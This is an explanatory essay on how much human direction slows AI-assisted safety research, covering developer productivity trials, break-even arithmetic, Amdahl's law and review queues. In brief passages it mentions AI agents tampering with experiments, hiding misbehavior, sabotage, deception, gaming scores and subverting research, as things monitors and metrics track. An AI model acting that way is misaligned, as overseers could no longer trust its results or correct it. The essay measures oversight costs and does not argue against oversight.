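# The research-speed cost of keeping humans in charge of AI-assisted safety research

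## What the speed cost is and how to measure it

The speed cost of keeping people in charge of AI safety research is how much slower the research goes than it would if AI systems carried on alone. This research studies how to keep AI systems doing what people intend, and how to notice when they don't. Much of it is experimental. Researchers train or prompt a model, test how it behaves, change something and test again. Until recently, people did nearly all of this themselves. At the leading AI companies, AI agents (AI systems that carry out many-step tasks, running code and using tools by themselves) now write most of the code and can run some experiments from start to finish. People still pick the problems, check the work and decide what to believe. That takes time, and an agent that has finished its task may sit idle until someone gets to it.

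### Work, review and decisions

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organization Apollo Research, divides AI research and development into three functions that a company can pass to AI agents: doing the work, reviewing it, and making decisions. The work includes tasks such as writing research code and preparing training data. Review means watching agents for harmful behavior and checking the quality of their plans and results. Decision-making includes setting direction, which means choosing the questions and experiments, and authorizing steps whose consequences would be severe or hard to reverse if they were wrong, such as a costly training run or a model release.

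Suppose a safety team wants to know whether a monitor, a program that reads an agent's activity and raises an alarm, catches agents that tamper with experiments. Someone has to build and run the test, then check that the code works as intended and that a high score means the monitor is good rather than that the tampering was easy to spot. Someone also has to choose this question over others, pick the next experiment, and eventually decide whether the company should rely on the monitor.

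Companies have handed over some of these functions much more than others. Pistillo and colleagues judge that companies have handed over nearly all of the work, and cite Anthropic's report that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of November 2026. They also calculate that people review less than 0.01% of agent activity there. That figure counts only dedicated safety review of transcripts that AI monitors have flagged, so it excludes cases where a researcher reads an agent's results before planning the next experiment. Companies have handed over decision-making least. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes people as still setting research priorities, judging which ideas and results to pursue, and deciding whether to scale, pause or deploy systems.

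Under human direction, people choose the problems, review AI work and decide what happens next, while AI does much of the execution. Under full automation, AI systems do the work, review it and decide what to do next without waiting for a person. Human direction can be close or loose. The research group Epoch AI has broken AI research and development into over sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. At level 3, agents do large chunks of a task under close direction. At level 4, they complete most of it from a high-level request, while people supervise, correct and approve. According to Anthropic's figures, cited by Pistillo and colleagues, Claude worked at level 4 on 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Both levels count as human direction, but approving every edit and reading one final report delay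 a project by very different amounts. An estimate of the speed cost therefore applies only to a particular way of directing, and it can go out of date in months.

### Two ratios that share one number

Research can be done by people alone, by people directing AI, or by AI alone. Uplift is a person's output with AI divided by their output without it. For a single project, that is the time people would need alone divided by the time they need with AI. The speed cost is the time people directing AI take to do a piece of research divided by the time AI alone would take to do work of equal quality.

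An invented example shows how the two differ. A project takes 100 days by people alone, 40 days when people direct AI, and 25 days when AI does everything. Uplift is 100/40, or 2.5. The speed cost is 40/25, or 1.6, so human direction adds 15 days to a project that would otherwise take 25. (Multiply the two ratios and the result is 4, the whole gain from people alone to AI alone.)

The only number the ratios have in common is the 40. A researcher could time the first two arrangements perfectly, learn that uplift is exactly 2.5, and still know nothing about the speed cost, because the third time could be almost anything:

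| People alone | People directing AI | AI alone | Uplift | Speed cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 40 days | 38 days | 2.5 | 1.05 |
| 100 days | 40 days | 25 days | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 100 days | 40 days | 5 days | 2.5 | 8 |
| 100 days | 40 days | 50 days | 2.5 | 0.8 |

In the last row, the agents spend weeks on a dead end that a person would have spotted early. A speed cost below 1 means human direction saves time.

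Uplift and the speed cost can rise together, so a large uplift doesn't mean that people are slowing the work down only slightly. If better agents cut the directed project from 40 days to 20 and the automated one from 25 to 5, uplift doubles to 5 and the speed cost rises from 1.6 to 4. The speed cost rises because the days that people take up shrink less than the days that agents take up (Amdahl's law is the general rule).

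Most published studies compare people working with AI to people working without it, so they measure only uplift. In early 2026, METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, surveyed 349 technical workers and asked, among other things, how long they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as the previous month's (METR, 2026). METR's randomized trials with software developers also compare work with and without AI, but METR reported in February that many developers now withhold tasks they don't want to do unaided (METR, 2026).

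Measuring the speed cost requires the third arm but not the unaided one. The third arm hardly exists outside narrow experiments, such as those with Anthropic's automated alignment researchers (agents that propose, run and revise safety experiments by themselves). Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic as reporting that Claude does not operate fully autonomously "for any measured subset of AI R&D work". Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that it has not reached the far end of the scale, where an AI system designs and develops its own successor with no human help. Nobody has timed the equivalent of the example's 25 for a whole research program, so people estimate it.

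### Speed, value and progress

"Faster" can mean that a fixed task takes less time, that a person produces more value in the same time, or that a whole field progresses more quickly, and these speedups can differ widely.

Fixed tasks are a problem for measuring uplift because people change what they do once AI makes some of it faster. In a May note, METR (2026) works through how large the uplift is in one such case. An engineer splits an eight-hour day evenly between documents and pull requests (proposed changes to code). Each document or pull request takes an hour, so the engineer finishes four of each. Then AI halves the time for a pull request. The engineer still splits the day evenly and now finishes four documents and eight pull requests.

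- On the old list of tasks, it is 1.33: eight hours of work now takes six.
- On the new list, it is 1.5: the day's output would once have taken twelve hours.
- In value, it lies between the two. If value is the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, an uplift of 1.41.

METR shows that this ordering holds whenever people divide their time to get the most value and know how much AI helps with each task. The gap widens as AI improves. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, the three answers are 1.67 on old tasks, 2.24 in value and 3 on new tasks. "Cadillac task" is METR's name for work that someone does only because AI has made it quick.

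The survey answers fit this pattern. The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed, while the median gain in value was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR phrased the question. These figures are self-reported, and METR suspects that even the value figures are too high. METR's (2026) analysis of coding-agent transcripts put the time saved on AI-assisted tasks at a factor of roughly 1.5 to 13 for seven METR technical staff. The analysis describes that factor as a soft upper limit on their true uplift.

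The same reasoning applies to the speed cost, though nobody seems to have used it there yet. Agents working alone might run two hundred variants of an experiment because each takes them little effort. A directed team would run only ten, since someone has to read the results. Timing both on all two hundred makes human direction look very slow, even though the extra 190 may have taught very little. The speed cost looks small if the comparison covers only the ten, but that leaves out what the agents might have found in the rest. A fair figure lies somewhere between and depends on what the additional experiments are worth.

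The progress of a whole company or field is a separate quantity, because it depends on computing power and on how well people absorb each other's results. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (Farach et al., 2026) reports a small-scale example from a pilot in which participants working with AI generated material faster than their teams could evaluate it together, and private sessions with a model left colleagues without a shared understanding of the work. OpenAI likewise expects its overall pace to lag behind the amount of code it produces and the number of experiments it runs.

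Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for company-wide progress. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets this threshold when its models' overall capabilities improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and when automation, rather than extra computing power, is a plausible cause. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), as cited by Pistillo and colleagues, AI is likely helping the company improve its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. People directed the research in both periods, so the doubling doesn't show how fast the company would go without them.

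### Why quality has to be equal

A project can finish sooner by stopping early, so the comparison should include the time needed to correct its result. If the automated project in the example ends on day 25 with a flawed result that takes another 20 days to fix, it takes 45 days in total, and the human-directed project is faster at 40. Unnecessary work by the directed team can also make the speed cost look higher than it is, for example if the team spends ten of its 40 days polishing a report nobody needed.

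Keeping a person involved may also change the quality of the work. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared human-AI combinations with the better of the two working alone. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the combinations did worse on average, with losses in decision tasks and gains in creating content. Where AI was better than people, adding a person usually produced worse results than AI alone. Where people were better, the combination beat both. These experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and measured performance rather than time, so they can't be used to estimate the speed cost. They do show that adding a person can raise or lower quality, which a study that records only finishing dates will miss.

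The speed cost is harder to measure in safety research than in most fields. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI systems may try to hide misbehavior, which makes it difficult to tell whether safety is improving. It adds that reasonable people disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific paper, and that defects may surface long after publication. Some problems are gradable, meaning that an agreed score shows whether a result is good. For these, a researcher can set a target score in advance and measure how long each arrangement takes to reach it. For other problems, someone has to judge whether two results are equally good, which is itself slow human work.

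### The comparison that would settle it

Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics for tracking the automation of AI research, and one comes close to measuring the speed cost. It uses randomized trials (experiments that assign people or tasks to conditions by chance) to compare human-only, human-AI and AI-only teams on the same research tasks. The organizers decide in advance how people and AI may interact. For example, people might review outputs, redirect the approach, supply context or take over parts of the task. The organizers then report each team's performance and the gaps between the teams.

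When a mixed team of people and AI comes out ahead, what the result means depends largely on the rules for how they interact. If people mostly oversee the AI's work, the result shows that oversight still improves the output, but if people and AI split the task and work side by side, it is not evidence about oversight.

To measure a speed cost with this design, the organizers would have to let each team work until it reached an agreed standard of quality, then compare the times. They could drop the human-only team, which is the most expensive to recruit. That would leave a comparison between AI alone and people with AI, which Chan and colleagues list as future work. The wider research on human-AI teams doesn't fill the gap. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026) reviews 53 experimental papers and finds a strong preference for pairing one person with one AI, in games, object classification,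 and aviation, military or space tasks. Those setups are rather different from a safety researcher running a dozen agents overnight.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Test tasks leave out much of the ambiguity and coordination of real research. The gap between teams will vary with people's skill and the choice of task, since long, vague projects favor collaboration, while well-defined projects that split into parallel parts favor AI alone. Results from different years are hard to compare because the participants differ. A trial would probably also understate how long an agent waits for a person to respond, because participants are at their desks waiting for it to finish, whereas in real research they may be in meetings, asleep, or busy with another agent's output.

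Other metrics in the same paper track what Chan and colleagues call oversight demand, meaning how much oversight the research process needs. The three-team trial is one of these, provided the interaction rules make people overseers. The others are:

- tests of whether models tend toward sabotage, deception or gaming their scores;
- surveys of how far AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, such as launching a training run;
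- the share of AI-produced work that turns out to have defects, which tracks demand indirectly, if the level of oversight stays constant;
- counts of incidents in which AI systems tried to subvert real research;
- lists of the actions that AI systems may take without human approval.

A rise in any of these suggests that people have more to check, but none gives the delay in days. Chan and colleagues would also log how researchers spend their hours, including time spent reviewing AI output. Those logs would not show the delay either, because an hour of review can hold up a project for an hour or a week, depending on when the reviewer gets to it. Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring clock time by adding up the lags from an agent's action to the monitor's alarm, from the alarm to human review, and from review to a fix. But their measure covers only safety alarms, so it would miss the time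 a finished experiment waits for someone to read it.

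## Time spent prompting, waiting and checking

A person who hands a task to an AI agent still spends time explaining what they want, waiting for the output, checking it, and then repairing it or starting again. This is the task's handling time. Researchers have measured it mainly in software development, where people can do similar tasks with and without AI and record how long each one takes. Much of safety research is also programming, so the results are relevant, but most of the trials predate the agents companies use today.

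### The break-even point for one task

Suppose a developer tries AI first and does the task by hand if the output is unusable. Let H be the time the task takes by hand, and let C be the time that goes into prompting, waiting and checking. The developer keeps a share q of the outputs, and a kept output needs r minutes of repair on average. The expected time for the task is then

C + q × r + (1 − q) × H

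which is shorter than H only if

C < q × (H − r).

Using AI for a task saves time on average only if the time spent prompting, waiting and checking is less than the chance of getting a usable output multiplied by the time that output would save.

Take an invented task that needs 60 minutes by hand. Prompting takes 5 minutes, waiting 5 and checking 20. The developer discards half the outputs and redoes those tasks by hand. Every task costs the first 30 minutes, and half of them cost another 60, so the average is 30 + 30 = 60 minutes. AI gains nothing here, although each usable output takes only half as long as the manual work. Modest changes to the numbers tip the balance either way:

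| Change to the example | Expected time with AI | Time by hand |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Checking takes 10 minutes | 50 minutes | 60 minutes |
| The developer keeps three outputs in four | 45 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Kept outputs need 10 minutes of repair | 65 minutes | 60 minutes |
| The developer knows the code well and works faster by hand | 50 minutes | 40 minutes |

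In the last row, the AI is as good as before, but the expert loses ten minutes by using it because there is less time to save. If each attempt has the same chance of success, asking the AI to try again instead of doing the work manually doesn't change the break-even point. The average time becomes C/q + r, which is below H under the same condition as before.

The calculation counts waiting as lost time. A developer who works on something else during those five minutes doesn't lose them, although the task finishes no sooner.

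Writing prompts can take as much time as an AI assistant saves. PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity* describes a randomized study of an assistant built on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. The assistant could produce complete and correct solutions to the study's tasks, but people who had it took 23 minutes on average, compared with 25 for people without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing prompts.

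Engineers who use newer agents still report this overhead. In a survey at one company, reported in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), 21% of respondents described the overhead of prompting, managing context and steering, and 18% described the overhead of checking output, which sometimes exceeded the time saved. Agents also change what developers have to check. A developer using autocomplete judges one suggestion at a time, but *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that a developer using an agent may have to understand changes across many files, follow a long run, decide when to step in, and answer requests for approval.

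### METR's early-2025 trial

The best-known evidence that time spent prompting, waiting and checking can outweigh the benefit of using AI is METR's study *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR paid 16 experienced developers $150 an hour to work on 246 tasks in open-source projects they already contributed to. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

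Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and split anything that would take longer than about two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. Then a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool, or none if they thought AI wouldn't help. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

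Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with 34 economists predicting an average saving of 39% and 54 machine-learning specialists predicting 38%.

The 19% comes from a regression that adjusts for how hard each task was:

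log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F

T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The effect on time is exp(β) − 1. By chance, the tasks with AI were slightly harder according to the forecasts, so adjusting for F changes the estimate. Without this adjustment, the gap in average times is 34%.

Developers reported their own times, which is a weakness, but on tasks with screen recordings the slowdown was nearly the same whether measured by recording length (25%) or self-report (24%). Some tasks had not been reviewed by the end of the study, so Becker and colleagues had to estimate the time developers would spend on revisions after code review. Even under extreme assumptions about those times, the slowdown was still between 14% and 23%.

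The developers' forecasts of how long tasks would take correlated fairly well with the actual times, at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without. They could also tell to some extent where AI would help, since it didn't slow them down on tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of the time. But they got the average effect of AI wrong, and their estimate of it barely changed after they finished the tasks.

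### Where the time went

Becker and colleagues labeled 143 hours of screen recordings by activity, in steps of about ten seconds, and analyzed the 84 hours left after removing faulty recordings. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, about 4% waiting for it, and more than either on prompting. The share of time with no activity on screen rose somewhat.

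Checking and waiting account for only part of the slowdown. If a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, checking takes about 11 minutes (9%) and waiting about 5 (4%). That total of 16 minutes is less than the 19 extra minutes, even before counting the coding time that AI saved. (This calculation is rough, since the recordings cover 44 of the 136 tasks with AI.) Some of the loss must have come from prompting, idle time, and work on failed attempts. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then reverted all the changes and did it by hand.

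The study found evidence for five of 21 possible causes of the slowdown. Most of the five correspond to terms in the break-even condition. The developers knew their code very well, so they could do the tasks quickly by hand, and the slowdown was larger on the kinds of task they knew best. The AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its outputs in Cursor, all of them said they had to modify AI code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. The projects were large and old, and AI made more stray edits in them. Developers also relied on unwritten knowledge of their projects that the AI didn't have, such as which odd-looking line has to stay because older versions depend on it. The fifth cause is overconfidence, which explains why developers kept using a tool that slowed them down when they were free to stop.

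The 44% can't be used directly as q in the formula, because a developer may ask for many outputs during one task. But it does show how little time there was to spare for prompting, waiting and checking. If 44% were the success rate for whole tasks, these steps together would have to take less than 44% of the manual time to save any time, even with no repairs.

The evidence for ten other possible causes of the slowdown was mixed or missing. One is inexperience with the tool. The slowdown didn't shrink over the first 50 hours with Cursor, but the only developer known to have more than 50 hours was about 25% faster with AI. A second developer later told METR that they had misreported their experience and had over 100 hours. When this person's tasks are included, the estimated speedup for developers with more than 50 hours falls to roughly zero. Another possible cause is that people accepted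 a slower pace because the work felt easier. Some developers said it felt easier, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study.

The study found evidence against the remaining six possible causes, which include cheating, outdated models and an unfamiliar editor. According to the paper, the trial was too small to separate the causes with much confidence, so its explanations are informed guesses, though the result itself is fairly solid.

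### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. The trial covered more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first trial. The other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. METR estimated that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new developers, it estimated a 4% reduction, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero change.

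METR calls this very weak evidence about how much AI now helps and thinks the true gain is probably larger, mainly because the people and tasks that AI would help most were missing. More developers than before either never joined or dropped out because they refused to do half their work without AI. The cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI.

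A trial can miss a large speedup if developers keep out the tasks where AI helps most. In a hypothetical example, a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand but two with AI. Across all ten, AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20. If the developer keeps the long task out of the trial, the trial shows no effect. A participant in the follow-up described avoiding this kind of task, which would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

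The first trial probably had some of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI. If AI helps most with long tasks, the two-hour limit also led the trial to understate its benefit. Nobody has estimated how much of the 19% slowdown would disappear if those tasks were included.

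In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), the blogger TFD tried to estimate the gains missing from the follow-up. TFD reanalyzed METR's data and found a 6% speedup over the whole sample. The speedup was 12% on tasks where the developer had expected AI to save at least an hour and 5% on the rest, and the developer who gained most was 25% faster. TFD then assumed that half of all tasks and developers were missing and that these resembled the high end of the sample, which raised the overall speedup to 20%. TFD chose these assumptions to favor large gains and doesn't offer the result as a best guess. The estimate also can't account for tasks like the 20-hour one, because nothing in the data resembles them.

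The other serious problem is timing, because some developers started an agent on one task and worked on something else until it finished. If they logged the whole period for both tasks, they counted the same hours twice and made AI look slower. If they logged only the minutes they spent on the agent's task, they recorded the handling time correctly but not how long the task took to finish. METR considers the recorded times unreliable for these developers. Its separate analysis of agent transcripts estimates working time from the messages people typed, so it doesn't rely on their logs, but it has no control group.

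### Earlier trials that found gains

Before METR's first trial, most experiments had found that AI made developers more productive. For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) hired 95 freelance programmers in 2022 to write a simple web server in JavaScript. About half got GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested code as the programmer typed. Among those who finished, programmers with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, 55.8% less than the 161 minutes taken by those without it (confidence interval 21% to 89%).

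The conditions suited the tool very well. Participants all started from the same skeleton code and could see the twelve automatic tests that decided whether the server worked. The clock stopped as soon as a version passed all twelve. Participants earned $160 if they finished in under 30 minutes and $20 if they took over 150. In terms of the break-even formula, checking took almost no time, and nobody had a reason to spend time repairing code that passed.

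Participants in this study underestimated the gain, putting it at 35% on average, so people's impressions can be wrong in either direction. Programmers who had just used Copilot for an hour or so gave no better an estimate than those who had only watched a one-minute demonstration, whose average was also 35%. This is one reason not to take the threefold speed gains in METR's 2026 survey at face value, and it also means that no standard discount would correct them.

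*How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 96 Google engineers did a complex task like those in their normal work, with or without three AI features. The engineers with AI were 21% faster, according to the comparison in Becker and colleagues' paper. Paradis and colleagues warn that a result from Google's internal tools in the summer of 2024 may not carry over to other tools or later years.

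The largest study, *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025), measured output instead of time. It combined three experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed manufacturer, with 4,867 developers in total. Each company gave a random group access to Copilot before the others. Many in these groups didn't use it at first (at Microsoft, only 8.5% signed up in the first two weeks), so the researchers estimated the effect on those who took up the tool because they were offered it. These developers completed 26% more pull requests a week, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points, which puts the 95% confidence interval at roughly 6% to 46%.

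The companies' separate results were 27%, 18% and 54%, and only Microsoft's was statistically distinguishable from zero. Results on quality were mixed. Reviewers at Microsoft approved a larger share of the pull requests, but the share of code that compiled successfully at Accenture fell by 17%.

### Why the trials disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. A developer who completes 26% more pull requests may have done more work, or may have split the same work into smaller pieces. METR fixed the list of tasks before the coin flip to rule this out. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) counted 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes in studies of AI coding assistants, and a typical study used only five. They conclude that the assistants can help, but that the evidence doesn't support any simple claim that holds across settings.

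Peng and colleagues and METR both timed fixed tasks but got opposite results. Differences between the tasks explain this better than differences in measurement. A small new program with automatic tests is quick to check and takes no background to write, whereas a change to a ten-year-old project has to satisfy demanding reviewers and fit existing code, which takes background the AI lacks.

*Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh et al., 2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, conjectures that most of the disagreement arises because gains are real on new code but shrink or reverse on mature code. It notes that none of the studies it reviewed set out to test this idea. METR's follow-up gives the conjecture little support. Its new developers worked on a mix that included smaller and newer projects, yet their estimated gain was smaller than that of the returning developers. The two groups' intervals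 overlap widely and many tasks were missing, so this isn't strong evidence against the conjecture either.

Different kinds of experience affect the benefit differently. In Cui and colleagues' study, newer and more junior developers gained the most, and Peng and colleagues found weaker signs of the same pattern. Experience with AI itself may increase the benefit, although METR had too little data to tell. Knowing a codebase well reduces the benefit, which fits the slowdown among the experts in METR's study. It also fits the survey in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, where 30% of engineers said the agent was mainly good for work in unfamiliar code or technologies, almost as many as named speed on their usual tasks. A quarter described tasks that they would otherwise have put off or given to someone else, and a trial that times a fixed list of tasks will mostly miss that benefit.

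The tools tested ranged from autocomplete in 2022 to agents in late 2025, but newer tools didn't always save more time. The oldest tool produced the largest time saving, on the task that was easiest to check. Only METR has tested many of the same developers twice, and its estimate moved from a slowdown to a probable speedup within a year. Better tools are the most likely reason, since the selection problems would have pushed the second estimate toward a slowdown.

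### Trials of agents in 2026

The trials of coding agents published in the second half of 2026 are small and used models well behind the current ones. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, July 2026) reported a randomized study in which 54 computer science students built a browser game similar to tic-tac-toe. One group had an agent that edited their code directly. The other had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so those students had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. The students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements.

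Students who used the agent also understood their code less well. They scored much lower than the chatbot group when Balepur and colleagues asked what their program contained and what particular pieces of it were for, though the gap did not hold for questions about how the program would behave after a change. Students who automatically accepted the agent's edits understood the least. All the students then had to extend their own programs without the agent, and the agent group's advantage mostly disappeared. Among students whose first version was equally good, those who had used the agent did worse at extending it.

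So a developer can reduce handling time by checking less, then lose time later, after a trial has stopped measuring it. It is unclear how common this is among professionals. Borg (2025) ran an experiment with 151 participants, nearly all of them professional developers, in which some people added a feature to a program with or without AI and others later extended the result without AI. If anything, the second group worked slightly faster on the AI-assisted code. That experiment tested whether other people could work with the code, while Balepur and colleagues tested whether the people who produced it could. The second test is probably more relevant to someone who has to vouch for a safety experiment.

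*Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (Fares and Herbold, October 2026) reports on four engineers who program industrial robots. On two days eight weeks apart, they worked half the day with an AI agent and half without, on tasks their team lead had drawn from real projects. The agent ran on GPT-OSS 120B, a model with downloadable weights, because customer data could not leave the company. It made the engineers faster only on highly repetitive code, and their skill with AI mattered more than their skill with robots. Results with the agent were better on the second day, partly because the researchers had by then given it the programming manual and the project's rules.

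Four engineers are too few for a general estimate, but the study shows how much a single day's measurement can depend on setup and practice. Fares and Herbold argue that productivity studies should follow people over time for this reason. Neither trial gives a usable estimate of handling time for current agents, which often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. An agent that does more work per request needs less prompting for each hour of work but leaves more output to check at the end.

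### What handling time says about human direction

METR's first result, 19% more time, is an uplift of 0.84. The follow-up's two estimates are about 1.22 and 1.04, and Peng and colleagues' is about 2.26. None of these measures the speed cost of keeping humans in charge, because no trial had a group in which AI worked alone. A slowdown in these trials means that developers would have been faster without the tool, and isn't evidence that AI alone would have been faster.

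In METR's first trial, the tool mostly couldn't have finished the job alone. Becker and colleagues mention early evidence that agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet without human help could often write the core of a solution for these projects but failed to meet all the requirements. They typically left out documentation or important tests, or broke the style rules. If AI alone never reaches the required quality, there is no AI-only time to compare with, so the speed cost can't be calculated.

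With a better model, the speed cost could be large even where AI doesn't speed up the developer. In the 60-minute example, AI saved the developer no time, so uplift was 1. Suppose the agent could check its own output as reliably as the developer does, in 5 minutes instead of 20, and try again whenever it failed. Each attempt would take 10 minutes and half would succeed, so the agent would finish in 20 minutes on average. The developer's 60 minutes would be three times as long, which is a speed cost of 3. If the agent couldn't identify its failures, it would finish even sooner, but half its results would be wrong and the comparison would no longer be between work of equal quality.

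The trials measure only part of how much human control slows research: the minutes a person spends on each task. Even these early figures need care, because METR's developers still wrote much of the code themselves. The 9% of their time spent on review and cleanup therefore describes people working with an assistant. When agents do nearly all the work, prompting and checking make up most of what a person does on a task. The trials also leave out the time a colleague spends reviewing the code and the wait for that review.

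## How one human step limits the whole process

An hour of human review adds little to a project that takes months, but a lot to one that agents could otherwise finish in an afternoon. Suppose a research project takes 100 days when people do all of it. People then keep the parts that take 10 of those days, such as choosing experiments and approving results, and AI takes over the other 90. If AI does its part five times as fast as people did, the project takes 10 + 18 = 28 days. If AI is fifty times as fast, the project takes 10 + 1.8 = 11.8 days, and no further increase in AI speed could bring it below 10.

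### Amdahl's law

The computer scientist Gene Amdahl made this argument in 1967 about computers with many processors. Adding processors does nothing for the part of a program that has to run one step at a time. For research, let h be the share of the original time that stays human, and let s be how many times faster AI does the rest. If the original project takes one unit of time, the human part still takes h and the AI part takes (1 − h)/s, so

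speedup = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s).

Suppose human steps take up a fraction h of a project's original time, and AI makes the rest s times faster. As s grows, the time spent on the AI part shrinks toward zero and the speedup of the whole project approaches a limit of 1/h. With h = 0.1, the project can go at most ten times faster.

The speed cost compares this project with one that AI does alone. If full automation would speed up every step by s, including the ones people had kept, the automated project takes 1/s. Dividing the two times gives

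speed cost = (h + (1 − h)/s) / (1/s) = 1 + h(s − 1).

For the 100-day project with h = 0.1:

| AI speed (s) | Human direction | Full automation | Speed cost | Days added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28 days | 20 days | 1.4 | 8 |
| 10 | 19 days | 10 days | 1.9 | 9 |
| 50 | 11.8 days | 2 days | 5.9 | 9.8 |
| 500 | 10.2 days | 0.2 days | 50.9 | 10 |

As AI gets faster, the same human share of the work slows the project by a larger factor. The delay in days barely changes, because people never add more than the 10 days they work. A team that needs one safety result before a model release should probably care about the delay in days. The factor matters more for a long series of projects, each building on the one before.

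The share h is the human share of the project's time before AI, which is easy to confuse with the human share after AI. At s = 50, people account for 85% of the directed project's 11.8 days, but h is still 0.1. Someone who logged that project and used 0.85 as h would get a speed cost of about 43 instead of 5.9.

The formula also assumes that AI would speed up every step equally. If AI did most of the work 50 times faster but the judgment steps only 5 times faster, the automated project would take 3.8 days and the speed cost would be 3.1. Steps that neither people nor AI can speed up reduce the speed cost further. Suppose 30 of the 90 days are training runs that take the same time whether a person or an AI starts them, which can happen when computing power is short. Then the directed project takes 41.2 days, the automated one takes 31.4, and the speed cost is only 1.3.

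Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, applies Amdahl's law to people working with agents and tries to explain where h comes from. In this model, people split up the work, check it, correct it, and make the "novel" decisions, where the agent can't predict what they want. Liang assumes that all of this effort grows in proportion to the size of the task. Better agents reduce the human effort per decision, but the total still grows in proportion to the task. In simulations where 30% of decisions were novel, a more accurate agent that caught most of its own errors cut human effort per decision from 0.84 to 0.36 units. These results follow from the model's assumptions, so they aren't evidence that real research behaves this way.

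### When changes queue for a reviewer

Amdahl's law treats a human step as taking a fixed time. But the step also includes the wait before the person gets to it, and that wait grows as agents produce more. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model the wait with queueing theory. Tasks arrive at random and compete for a limited amount of human attention. The average wait before someone starts on a task is

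(b / (1 − b)) × ((1 + c²) / 2) × average handling time.

Here b is the share of the reviewer's time that incoming work takes up, and c measures how much handling times vary (their standard deviation divided by their average). If handling times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones, c is 1. The average time from submission to the end of review is then simply

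1 / (capacity − arrivals).

For one reviewer who can handle 10 changes a day:

| Changes arriving per day | Reviewer's time taken up | Average time per change | Average number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 days | 19 |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 days | 99 |
| Above 10 | All of it | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |

The review itself takes a tenth of a day on average in every row, and the rest is waiting. Changes wait even when the reviewer has enough time overall, because several may arrive together and the reviewer can't use an earlier quiet hour to review them. Going from 5 changes a day to 9.5 nearly doubles the output, but each change takes ten times as long to get through. If a project needs 20 reviewed changes in a row, review adds 4 days at the lower rate and 40 at the higher one. With 12 changes arriving a day, the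 backlog grows by about 2 a day, so after 50 working days a new change has about 100 others ahead of it and waits about ten days.

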